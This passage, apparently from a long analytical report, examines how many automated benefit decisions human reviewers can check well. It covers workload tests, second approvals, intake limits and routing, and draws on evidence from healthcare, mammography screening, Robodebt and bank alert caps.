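Suppose the agency counts a catch rate below 70% as failure. Its curve predicts failure at about 10 minutes per case, or 314 cases a day with ten reviewers. If reviewers refuse to rush, the backlog starts growing at 263 cases a day.

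To check the prediction, the agency could replay cases at 12, 10.5, 9, 7.9 and 6.3 minutes per case. Each reviewer should get the speeds in a random order, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same one. The agency should fit a curve through all the results instead of stopping at the first bad one. With 40 wrong proposals at each speed, reviewers who catch 75% on average would score 65% or lower by chance about one time in ten.

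Going this far with live cases would be hard to justify, because the agency would be rushing decisions about real people to see how many go wrong. Even with rechecks, some mistakes would get through. A live test can stop at the expected peak, or sooner if results on seeded cases fall below a limit the agency set beforehand.

### When reviewers know about the test

People often work more carefully while someone is watching. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports an example from an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Human observers found that staff cleaned their hands on 56% of the occasions when they should have in one phase of the study and 65% in another. An electronic system recorded 40% when no observer was present. The equipment probably doesn't explain the gap, because the system recorded 71% while observers were there in the second phase.

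Other studies have found gaps of 7 to 34 percentage points between open and covert observation, according to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*. The American guidance *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* says hospitals shouldn't use open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care. It adds that covert observation can also give biased results if staff notice the observer.

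The effect on case reviewers may be smaller because a hurried reviewer who tries harder still doesn't have the time needed to find an error in a file, whereas cleaning hands takes seconds and depends largely on remembering to do it.

Another problem with replay is that reviewers know their answers have no consequences. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists reading test images wanted to recall between 18.5% and 34% of the women for further checks, compared with the usual rate of about 10% at a first screening in Australia. They may have flagged more because no real patient would be recalled, because they expected more cancers in a test, or because they lacked the patients' histories and earlier images.

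The agency can check for the same distortion by counting how many correct proposals reviewers change. If reviewers normally change 3% of correct proposals but change 10% in the replay, they are probably more suspicious than usual, and their catch rate may be too high as well. In that case, the difference in catch rate between speeds is more informative than either catch rate alone.

### Published tests

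Published load tests of whole review teams seem to be rare. In fraud detection, Alves and colleagues used simulations, as did Deng. The Indianapolis study of hurried cervical screeners came closer to a staged live test. YouTube's loss of moderators in 2020 and HMRC's Child Benefit rollout put real pressure on review, but neither was a planned test, and the people affected had no special protection.

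Hospital mass-casualty exercises are a better model for organising a workload test. In *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*, Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017) describe an exercise they piloted at nine American hospitals. The hospital picks a week, and only one member of staff knows the day and time. Four outside assessors arrive, tell the emergency department that an exercise is starting and announce a bombing nearby. Every 15 minutes, they hand over a list of imaginary patients, and staff have to find a specific bed for each seriously injured patient. A spreadsheet tracks the number of free treatment spaces throughout.

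No patients move during the exercise, so real care can continue. But it lasts only 75 minutes and tests space and communication more than staffing or supplies. It also assumes that a space becomes free as soon as staff name a bed elsewhere. The researchers agreed not to keep or publish individual hospitals' results, so their report shows that hospitals can run such an exercise but doesn't show how well they coped.

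In the pilots, the assessors didn't absorb the detailed manual, and adding more detail made this worse. The designers replaced most of the paper materials with a spreadsheet that listed what each assessor should read aloud or record, and when.

A benefits agency could copy the one-week window and the single informed insider. It could tell reviewers that a test will take place within the next three months, which is fairer than complete secrecy and still prevents them from preparing for a particular day.

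### Setting pass marks

The agency should write down its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who sees a catch rate of 66% may decide that 65% is enough.

| Measure | Pass mark for the ten-day peak |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | At least 70% |
| Oldest waiting case | No more than four working days |
| Cases reviewed in less than the required time for their type | No more than 10 percentage points above the share in quiet weeks |
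| Catch rate for each group of claimants | No more than 10 percentage points below the overall rate |

Accepting a catch rate of 70% instead of the usual 75% means that on a day with 40 wrong proposals, reviewers miss 12 instead of 10. The agency should say openly that it tolerates this during a peak, and for how long. It also has to decide how to treat uncertain results. If reviewers catch 56 of 80 seeded errors, exactly 70%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 79%, so a cautious agency would require a higher score to pass the test.

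The share of hurried cases needs to be compared with the share in quiet weeks because required times are averages. Simple files need six minutes on average, so some can be reviewed properly in four. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how many cases reviewers approve per hour and how often they escalate a case. A jump in escalations could mean the team is keeping up by passing its work to someone else.

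The agency should check results by group because a good average can hide a bad result for people with complicated cases, such as disputed households. It should also check results for groups such as disabled claimants and people who need an interpreter. The catch rate for a small group is hard to measure, though. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded errors in one group's cases, the true rate could be from about 53% to 89%. The agency can pool several tests to narrow this range. Waiting times are easier to compare because the agency has them for every case.

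A pass mark based only on the worst day would miss how long the problem lasts. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes dividing performance at each point by performance before the disruption and averaging the shortfall:

average loss = (1/K) × Σ max(0, 1 − pₖ)

K is the number of periods and pₖ is performance in period k as a share of the baseline. Suppose the agency's catch rate falls from 75% to 60%, which is 0.8 of its baseline. If it recovers after two of the ten days, the average loss is 0.04. If it stays at 60% for all ten days, the average loss is 0.20, although the catch rate on the worst day is the same in both cases.

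Liu designed the measure for people receiving bad AI advice, but the calculation works equally well for workload. The score means little unless the organisation also reports the baseline, the disruption and the observation period.

### When to test again

The FCA requires firms to repeat their scenario tests regularly, as well as after a material change or improvements that followed an earlier test. Firms must also review what went wrong after a real disruption. American health care coalitions have had to run a surge exercise every year since July 2021, according to the *MRSE Recipient Review Guide* from ASPR, the US government's health emergency office. Earlier versions of the exercise had to come with little or no notice, but ASPR says this is no longer required, so coalitions can now prepare for it.

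For the benefits agency, a material change would include a new model, a different threshold for flagging cases, a rule change, a shorter deadline or the loss of a specialist. The agency can assess some of these changes by calculation, without running a test. If it cut its team from ten reviewers to nine, each case on an ordinary day would get 11.8 minutes even with everyone present, so the agency would fail its own standard.

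A model change requires a new replay, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. If the new model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may take longer to find, and 12 minutes may not be enough.

The agency should also finish its yearly test well before any peak it can predict. If it failed the test in the week before the renewal deadline, it would not have time to bring in extra reviewers, because new contractors take weeks to become useful.

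## What a second approval adds and costs

An agency that fails its workload test, or makes a mistake that reaches the newspapers, may require a second person to approve every decision. Two people can catch more errors than one, but the second approval takes time that reviewers may not have.

### What a second person can catch

Reviewers notice different things. One may know tenancy rules well, while another is quick to spot a mistyped income. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if two inspectors each find 70% of defects and work completely independently, they find 91% between them. Both miss a defect only 9% of the time (30% of 30%). A second person may also catch a colleague who rushes or cheats.

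A second approver would need to check different cases to catch fraud than to catch mistakes. A reviewer at the invented agency who wanted to protect a friend's payment would cancel a correct proposal, so catching this fraud would require checking the 24 proposals that reviewers change on an ordinary day. The mistakes that cost claimants money are among the 216 proposals that reviewers confirm, six of which are wrong. A second approver checking those would find at most one error in every 36, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

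A second reviewer adds protection if either reviewer can stop a wrong proposal, but reduces it if both must agree to stop one. Requiring both to agree also gives hurried reviewers another reason to confirm. The agency could guard against fraud without making changes take longer by checking a random sample of changed proposals afterwards.

### Six more minutes per case

Suppose a second approver spends six minutes checking every proposal after the usual 12-minute review, and either person can stop it. Each case then takes 18 minutes. With everyone present, the ten reviewers can handle 175 cases a day instead of 262, so on an ordinary day, when 240 arrive, the backlog grows by 65 cases.

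At that pace, reviewers can decide only 875 waiting cases within the five-day deadline. The backlog passes this limit on the 14th ordinary day, and from then on about 65 proposals a day take effect without review, including six or seven that are wrong. With a single review of every case, the team missed six wrong proposals a day, so adding a second approver would leave slightly more people losing money by mistake, even if that approver never missed an error. In a peak of 400 cases a day, the backlog would pass its limit on the fourth day instead of the tenth.

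The agency could hire enough people to keep utilisation at 0.85 with normal absence, which would take a roster of 18 instead of 12. The second check would then cut missed errors from six a day to three or four. But judging by the curve from the reviewers' trial, giving the extra six minutes to the first reviewer would catch about as many errors.

### Splitting 12 minutes between two people

Without new staff, the second reviewer's time has to come out of the first reviewer's. By the same curve, one reviewer misses 25% of wrong proposals in 12 minutes and 47% in six. If two people spend six minutes each and miss errors independently, they both miss 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%, of them. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only half the errors they would catch alone, the pair misses 34%.

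The 22% is optimistic, because a second person reading the same file can't see the tenth of errors that don't show in it. Of the errors that do show, each reviewer misses a share of e^(−0.15 × 6), or e^(−0.9), so the pair misses:

e^(−0.9) × e^(−0.9) = e^(−1.8)

One reviewer working for 12 minutes misses exactly the same share. Splitting the time between two reviewers gains nothing if they have the same file and the same skill. The pair does better only if the second reviewer knows something the first doesn't or can look up something the first can't.

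Both reviewers also have to open and read the file. If each has six minutes, opening the file and recording a decision takes three, which leaves three for reading. Reading alone normally takes four. The right-hand column of the table accounts for this.

| How the 12 minutes are used | Errors missed if all the time counts | Errors missed if each person loses three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One full review | 25% | 25% |
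| Two independent six-minute reviews | 22% | 35% |
| Two six-minute reviews, with the second catching half as much | 34% | 47% |

After allowing for those lost minutes, two independent reviewers would need about 14 minutes in total to match one person working for 12. The team could then handle about 223 cases a day, fewer than the 240 that arrive.

### Two nurses checking medicines

Many hospitals have a second nurse check a medicine before the first one gives it to the patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies of the practice, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 examined whether double checking changed the harm to patients. The review concluded that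 the evidence was insufficient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara had reached the same conclusion in *Double checking the administration of medicines* (2012).

Some evidence supports double checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. That is over a quarter fewer errors, but the difference is less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one in a simulation, though many errors still got past both.

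Another simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs in 41 two-hour sessions with planted errors. Each pair used single checking and independent double checking in random order. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when two checked independently. If the second nurse had caught errors at the same rate as the first and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%.

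Only experienced nurses benefited from double checks. They caught 82.5% of errors with a double check and 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67.0% with a double check and 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they were relying on the second checker. The double check took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

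The nurses in that experiment checked separately because the researchers asked them to, but nurses on real wards seldom do. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, including observations of 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did one for only 1.0% of them. For another 92.5%, a second nurse checked after the first had shared details that could influence the result.

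Where the hospital required a double check, errors were about as common when nurses did one (72 per 100 doses) as when they didn't (71). Where the check was optional, nurses who chose to do one made fewer errors (29 per 100 doses, compared with 37). They may have asked for help when they felt unsure, which is when a second look should be most useful. They may also have been more careful in general.

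Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip double checks when they are busy or when no second nurse is free. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 83% said that staff shortages and high workload were barriers to double checks. Staff may therefore skip a second approval at peak workload, even if it works in a quiet week and the written procedure still requires it.

Nurses can also complete the check and miss an error in front of them. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have corrected 29 errors at the double check but caught none. In 14 of those cases, they had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

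Removing a required second check doesn't always cause obvious harm. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation of ending mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase among the 4,417 children studied over 40 months. An evaluation of this size could still miss a small rise in very rare harms.

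### Less effort when someone else checks too

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Cymek tested for it in two experiments with about 60 people each. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors.

In the first experiment, the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. Nobody reduced their effort, and pairs found 71% of the targets while people working alone found 40%. But pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 for one person. The experiment therefore measured the gain from adding a second inspection, and an organisation that splits the time for one inspection between two people shouldn't expect the same gain. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair over the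 whole experiment compared with 1.6 per person working alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a supposed partner who was nearly always right. They spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. Even so, when the partner's marks stopped in the last quarter of the experiment, pairs found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%.

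Results were worse when people also had other tasks. Cymek reports earlier experiments in which second inspectors checked much less once they saw the verdicts of a reliable colleague, and so found fewer defects. In another experiment, two people who monitored automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant at the same time checked no more of them in total than one person did alone. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may increase loafing, which would make a second approver least useful during a peak, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

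People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. One group received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot marked nearly 95% of the defects but missed five towards the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

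Both groups looked at almost all of every board and took their time, so the difference wouldn't have shown up in a log of minutes or pages opened. A reviewer at the benefits agency is in a similar position to the students who followed the robot, because the automated system has already made a decision. A second approver would review the case after both the system and a colleague.

### The Swedish mammography trial

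In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which scans needed two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

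In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers. The table combines figures from Gommers and colleagues with detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that covers all three published analyses of the trial.

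| | AI support, one or two readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers and did less reading. Their reading workload was 44.3% lower in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, and 44.2% lower in the full trial.

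The main worry was that a single reader would miss cancers that then appeared before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, a difference that chance could explain. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the researchers could rule out a 20% increase, as they had set out to do. Sánchez points out that none of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

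Radiologists still gave a second reading to the scans where it was most likely to matter. If double reading means two readings per scan, a 44% cut in readings implies that they read only about one scan in eight twice. *Performance across different versions* ran the trial's software version on other mammograms, and 87% of the cancers found at screening scored 10. So the small group of scans with two readers probably contained most of the cancers that radiologists could find. But only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had scored 10, so a rule like this would give more than half of them a single reading.

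The AI group in the trial had fewer second readings than the other group, but it also had software to help detect cancers. The software may have more than made up for the missing readings, so the trial doesn't show that dropping second readings is harmless in itself. An organisation that only cut second readings could get a worse result.

Software can also replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with 115,973 British mammograms. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers also ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that they would need to reset the software's threshold.

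### Choosing cases for a second review

The benefits agency could also give every proposal one full review and add a second only where the risk is high. Suppose it used a risk score to select 24 of the day's 240 proposals, and these included 12 of the day's 24 wrong ones. The first reviewers would miss three of those 12. Second reviews of the 24 selected proposals, at six minutes each, would take 144 minutes a day and catch one or two of the three. Second reviews of all 240 would take 1,440 minutes and catch only two or three of the six missed errors.

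The score shouldn't simply be the system's confidence in its own proposal, because a system that misreads a form can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Staff could test a score on old cases to see how many known errors it flags. They should also send a few randomly chosen low-scoring proposals for a second review, to find errors the score misses. A proposal to stop someone's whole income might deserve a second review even if its score is low.

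Zhao and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to require double checks mainly in higher-risk situations. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies, seems to support double-checking everything instead. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double check didn't differ significantly from those that checked everything, so the checks may not explain the gap. Units with more errors, or better reporting of them, may have chosen different rules.

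A second review is most likely to help if the second reviewer decides before seeing the first reviewer's answer and has time to read the file. Ideally, they also have something the first reviewer lacked, such as a payroll record or experience with self-employed claimants. Hiding the first reviewer's answer is easy, but both reviewers would still see the system's proposal and might make the same mistake by relying on it. The agency could also hide the proposal from the second reviewer and ask them to work out the claimant's entitlement from the records, but this would take longer than six minutes.

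Second reviews of just 24 cases a day would use more than half of the team's 270 spare minutes. After the ten-day peak, the backlog would take 131 working days to clear instead of 61. The agency would therefore do better to suspend most second reviews until it has caught up. It should tell the first reviewers when it does, because they may check less carefully if they expect a second review.

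## Reducing cases and limiting the automated process

Even without second reviews, the hypothetical agency's ten reviewers can spend the full 12 minutes on only 262 cases a day, and 400 arrive each day during the peak. The agency can't train six more people at short notice, but it can issue fewer proposals because it runs the system that issues them.

### An intake limit

An intake limit caps how many decisions the automated process may issue in a period, according to reviewer capacity. To leave room for long cases and interruptions, the agency could aim for a utilisation of 0.85. Each reviewer can handle 26.25 cases a day, so the daily limit is:

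0.85 × 26.25 × reviewers present

That gives 223 cases with ten reviewers present and 178 with eight. HMRC did something similar, though less precisely, when it restarted its Child Benefit exercise at 50 new enquiries a week.

A limit also reduces the harm from sudden faults. If a corrupted payroll file produced 3,000 proposals overnight, the system would issue 223 the next morning and hold the rest, giving reviewers a chance to notice the pattern before most claimants were at risk.

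Like the backlog limit, an intake limit is safer in minutes of work than in cases, but the estimated minutes can be too low. Naito therefore proposes capping the time reviewers actually spend and carrying unfinished work over to the next day:

Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)

Q is the backlog in minutes of work, A is the work that enters the queue that day, and K is the cap on reviewing time. Under this rule, reviewers never have to exceed K minutes, however wrong the estimates are. But the backlog grows without end if A stays above K, so the agency also has to limit what enters the queue.

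During the ten-day peak, the intake limit would hold back 177 proposals a day, or 1,770 in total. The five-day deadline starts only when the system issues a proposal. Until then, payments continue and a wrong proposal does no harm. The system should recalculate held proposals from current records before it issues them, because some will no longer apply.

These proposals are still a backlog, even though they aren't in the reviewers' queue. With ten reviewers, the backlog would never clear under the limit of 223 proposals a day, because 240 new ones arrive on an ordinary day. Even at full capacity, the team would need about 79 working days to clear it. With twelve people on the roster and normal absence, the limit averages 241 a day, just enough for ordinary volume. An intake limit can protect a properly staffed team during a peak, but it can't make up for year-round understaffing.

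### Pauses and other ways to reduce volume

The agency has several other options. The table suggests rules it could adopt for each.

| Measure | Trigger | Who may lift it | What happens to the cases held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake limit | More proposals than the reviewers present can handle | Nobody on the day; the head of review may change the formula after a new workload test | They wait while payments continue |
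| Pause | 1,050 cases in the review queue | The head of review, once the queue is down to 525 | They wait, then enter the queue at the rate the intake limit allows |
| Narrower scope | Reviewers miss too many errors in one type of case | The head of review, after reviewers pass a replay test on that type | Staff investigate the most serious by hand, and the rest wait |
| Automating only favourable decisions | None, because this is a standing rule | Senior managers, after a legal check | Unfavourable proposals wait for a person |
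| Return to the manual process | A data fault, or a failed workload test | The chief executive, after the system passes a new test | Staff take the strongest cases and leave the others |

The person who lifts a restriction shouldn't also have a savings target to meet.

A pause stops the system from issuing any new proposals. The backlog limit is 1,312 cases with ten reviewers, but the agency should pause at 1,050, the limit with eight reviewers, in case two fall ill while the queue is full. Without an intake limit, the queue would reach 1,100 at the end of the peak's eighth day. Reviewers would bring it below 525 on the third day of the pause. By then the system would be holding about 1,040 new proposals, and issuing them all at once would push the queue back over 1,312.

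The software should start the pause without waiting for a manager. Waiting would be even riskier with groups of AI agents. Reid and colleagues list, among the concerns about such groups, that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene.

Excluding hard cases from the automated process can free a disproportionate share of reviewing time. Disputed households and other hard cases make up a quarter of the agency's proposals but take 62.5% of the reviewing time. If the system stopped issuing proposals for them during the peak, reviewers would have 300 simple cases a day, which take 1,800 minutes. They could spend the remaining 1,350 minutes on 45 of the 100 hard cases. The other 55 would wait, and some of the largest overpayments might be among them.

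When an agency automates only favourable decisions, the system may approve a case on its own, but a person must examine every refusal or cut, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot. This saves reviewers time if many of their cases end in approval. It would save no time at the invented agency, where reviewers see only proposals to stop or cut payments.

A wrong approval also does harm, sometimes to the person who receives it, as when Britain's carers later had to repay their allowance. Some favourable decisions harm other people. If an employer's software automatically accepts the highest-scoring candidates, fewer places remain for those waiting for a human review.

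Returning to the manual process works only if staff can still carry it out. If investigating a claim without the system takes 40 minutes, the ten reviewers could investigate 78 claims a day, about a third of the ordinary volume. That may be acceptable for a week while developers repair a data feed. An agency that abolished the old forms and lost its experienced staff years ago may be unable to investigate claims manually at all.

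### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can also issue every decision but send only the riskiest to reviewers. This is normal in fraud detection. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online shops where a model handles thousands of purchases a day and people see perhaps 5% of them.

The simplest rule sends a person the cases where the model is least confident. This can waste the person's time, because a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for the person. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods called learning to defer, which also estimate how likely the person is to be right and refer the cases where the person would do better than the model.

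Leitão and colleagues found two problems with these methods that matter for workload. The methods ignored each analyst's capacity. Many also trained the model together with the rule for deferring cases, so the model could fail to learn the kinds of case that people usually handled and would perform badly on them if the analysts were away.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses both. It trains one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to decide a given case correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a working team normally has. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit for that batch.

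In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, and it did significantly better than an earlier method in five of six scenarios. Counting each missed fraud as 1, errors in one scenario cost 4.58 per 100 alerts when the model decided every alert. Sharing the alerts at random between the model and the analysts lowered this to 4.0, and choosing who got which alert lowered it to 3.4. About half of the gain therefore came from involving the analysts. In the scenario where wrongly rejecting a customer cost least, the method was no better than random assignment.

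As a side effect, the best analyst may get the hardest cases and then appear to perform worse than colleagues. The 2024 paper suggests giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment has a simple form. Each case x should go to the person or model a with the highest value of:

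μₐ(x) − λₐ

Here μₐ(x) is the chance that a decides the case correctly, and λₐ is a "shadow price" for using some of a's limited time. Suppose a specialist at the agency would be right in 96% of simple cases and 85% of hard ones, and the system alone in 93% and 60%. If λₐ is 0.10 for the specialist and zero for the system, the specialist scores 0.86 on a simple case and the system 0.93, so the system decides it. On a hard case the specialist scores 0.75 and the system 0.60, so the specialist decides it. The specialist is more accurate on both kinds of case, but the difference is only 3 percentage points on simple cases and 25 on hard ones.

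The method learns these chances as cases arrive, and raises the penalty for assigning cases to anyone who has recently had more than their share. In experiments with images, text and bank data, it made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of work tested. When two image classifiers shared medical scans equally, for example, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had access to the results in advance. Assigning bank cases in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one at a time.

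I doubt that a benefits agency could use this method as it stands. It assumes that someone learns the right answer immediately after each decision, but the agency may wait months for an appeal. It also treats capacity as a long-run share of cases, which doesn't protect reviewers during a peak. If their share is 10%, they get twice as many cases on a day when twice as many arrive. The 2024 method handles peaks better because it sets a maximum number of cases per person.

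Either way, the machine alone decides every case that doesn't go to a person. Suppose the agency sent 223 of its 400 daily peak proposals to reviewers and let the other 177 take effect, and that it routed cases well enough that only 3% of those 177 were wrong. About five people a day would lose money without review. The other 223 proposals would contain the remaining 35 errors, and reviewers would miss about nine of them. That makes 14 wrong outcomes a day, compared with 15 if reviewers rushed through all 400.

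For that small gain, 177 people a day would get no human review, and in Britain the agency would have to give them the safeguards for solely automated decisions. Routing seems more useful for choosing which proposals to issue first. The agency could use the same scores but hold the other 177 proposals instead of letting them take effect.

### When fewer decisions protect people

Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, shows what can happen when an organisation removes the limit that manual work imposes. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. Staff followed up about 20,000 of the strongest discrepancies a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

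The Robodebt scheme automated most of the department's intervention process. The aim was to make as many interventions in a week as the department had usually made in a year, around 20,000, according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, which covers the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The department then had to hire short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise to deal with the enquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

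The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. At 20,000 interventions a year, the department could have reached only about 100,000 people in the same five years.

The scheme often calculated debts by averaging a year's income across fortnights, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular earnings. A limit on volume would have reduced the number of people harmed before anyone stopped the scheme, and officers who still had to contact employers might have exposed the error sooner. But debts calculated this way would still have been unlawful, and more reviewers following the same method would have approved the same wrong debts.

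### When fewer alerts hide harm

US Bank used software to search for suspicious transactions and generate money-laundering alerts. The bank set the software to generate a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office. It also capped the six searches that produced the most alerts. In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that staffing alone determined how many alerts they worked on.

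On paper this resembles the benefits agency's intake limit, but any crime behind a suppressed alert continued.

The bank had good evidence that it was missing suspicious activity. Its investigators regularly checked a sample of transactions just below the caps, and in the year to November 2011, half of those they checked led the bank to report suspicious activity to the authorities. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank instead ended the testing in April 2012.

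The bank also had a rule that an account couldn't trigger the same search again for 90 days, however suspicious it looked. A review of three searches in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. When the bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, because of the suppressed alerts alone.

FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million, saying the bank had capped its alerts instead of increasing its capacity. Four American agencies announced penalties totaling $613 million, according to the law-firm summary *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

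An organisation may still have good reasons to reduce alerts, because badly designed searches produce many false alarms. The bank's own test, in which investigators check a random sample of what the system no longer flags, is a sensible way to find out whether a reduction is safe. If they find almost nothing, the organisation has lost little, but if half of the sample deserves a report, the organisation needs more investigators.

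### Limiting the activity that needs checking

Regulators took a different approach with N26, a fast-growing German online bank that had been late in reporting suspicious transactions. In October 2021 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, ordered it to take on no more than 50,000 new customers a month. The bank had been signing up about 170,000 a month, according to Finextra's *N26 puts a positive spin on BaFin customer cap*.

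BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) explains that slower growth would let the bank put more resources into identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicions. People who couldn't open an account made no transactions there, so the cap reduced the work without leaving existing transactions unchecked. Some criminals may have opened accounts at another bank instead.

BaFin also decided in advance who could change the cap. A special commissioner reported on the bank's progress, and BaFin could relax the cap in stages as the bank fixed its problems. BaFin had raised the cap to 60,000 before lifting it on 1 June 2024, according to RTÉ's *German online bank N26 says new customer limit lifted*. The cap had stalled N26's growth, and the bank spent over €100 million on compliance in two years, as Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) reports.

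So N26 bore much of the cost of its own weak controls, which gave it a reason to improve them. US Bank's caps had the opposite effect because they saved it money on staff. But N26's improvement was incomplete. In December 2025 BaFin found new failings, appointed another special monitor and limited the bank's new business in the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's *German regulator tightens oversights on N26 bank after compliance lapses*.

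The European Central Bank seems to have used a similar restriction since. It reportedly limited new products at Revolut, another online bank, until Revolut's internal controls improved (finews.ch, *EZB bremst Revolut bei Produkte-Offensive aus*, 2026).

Air traffic control offers a comparison, although controllers don't review automated decisions. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, controllers worked without pay and many towers were short of staff. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, by 4% from 7 November and by 6% a few days later. It dropped a planned increase to 10% and ended the cuts on 17 November, after the shutdown was over and staffing had improved. Controllers don't have to handle cancelled flights, so the cuts reduced both their workload and the risk. Passengers faced delays and cancelled trips, but they at least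 knew about the disruption.

### Choosing between fewer cases, more staff and another approval

An organisation whose reviewers are struggling could work through these steps:

1. Ask what happens if the system doesn't issue a case. If harm continues unseen, as with a money-laundering alert, add staff or limit the underlying activity. Cut alerts only if a random sample shows that little is lost.
2. Compare the available time per case with the required time. If reviewers are already short of time, don't add an approval step.
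3. Estimate how long the shortage will last. Holding cases back can cover a few weeks. A permanent shortage calls for more staff or a narrower scope.
4. If reviewers have enough time and still miss too many errors, add a second approval for the riskiest cases.
5. For each option, write down who bears the delay and the longest they may have to wait.

The table compares the options for the agency's peak of 400 proposals a day, of which 40 are wrong.

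| Option | Wrong proposals caught per day | Wrong proposals that take effect per day | Delay | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers rush | 25 | 15 | None | Claimants |
| Intake limit of 223 | 17 | 5 or 6 | 177 proposals a day wait | Public funds |
| 18 reviewers present | 30 | 10 | None, once the new staff have trained | The agency's budget |
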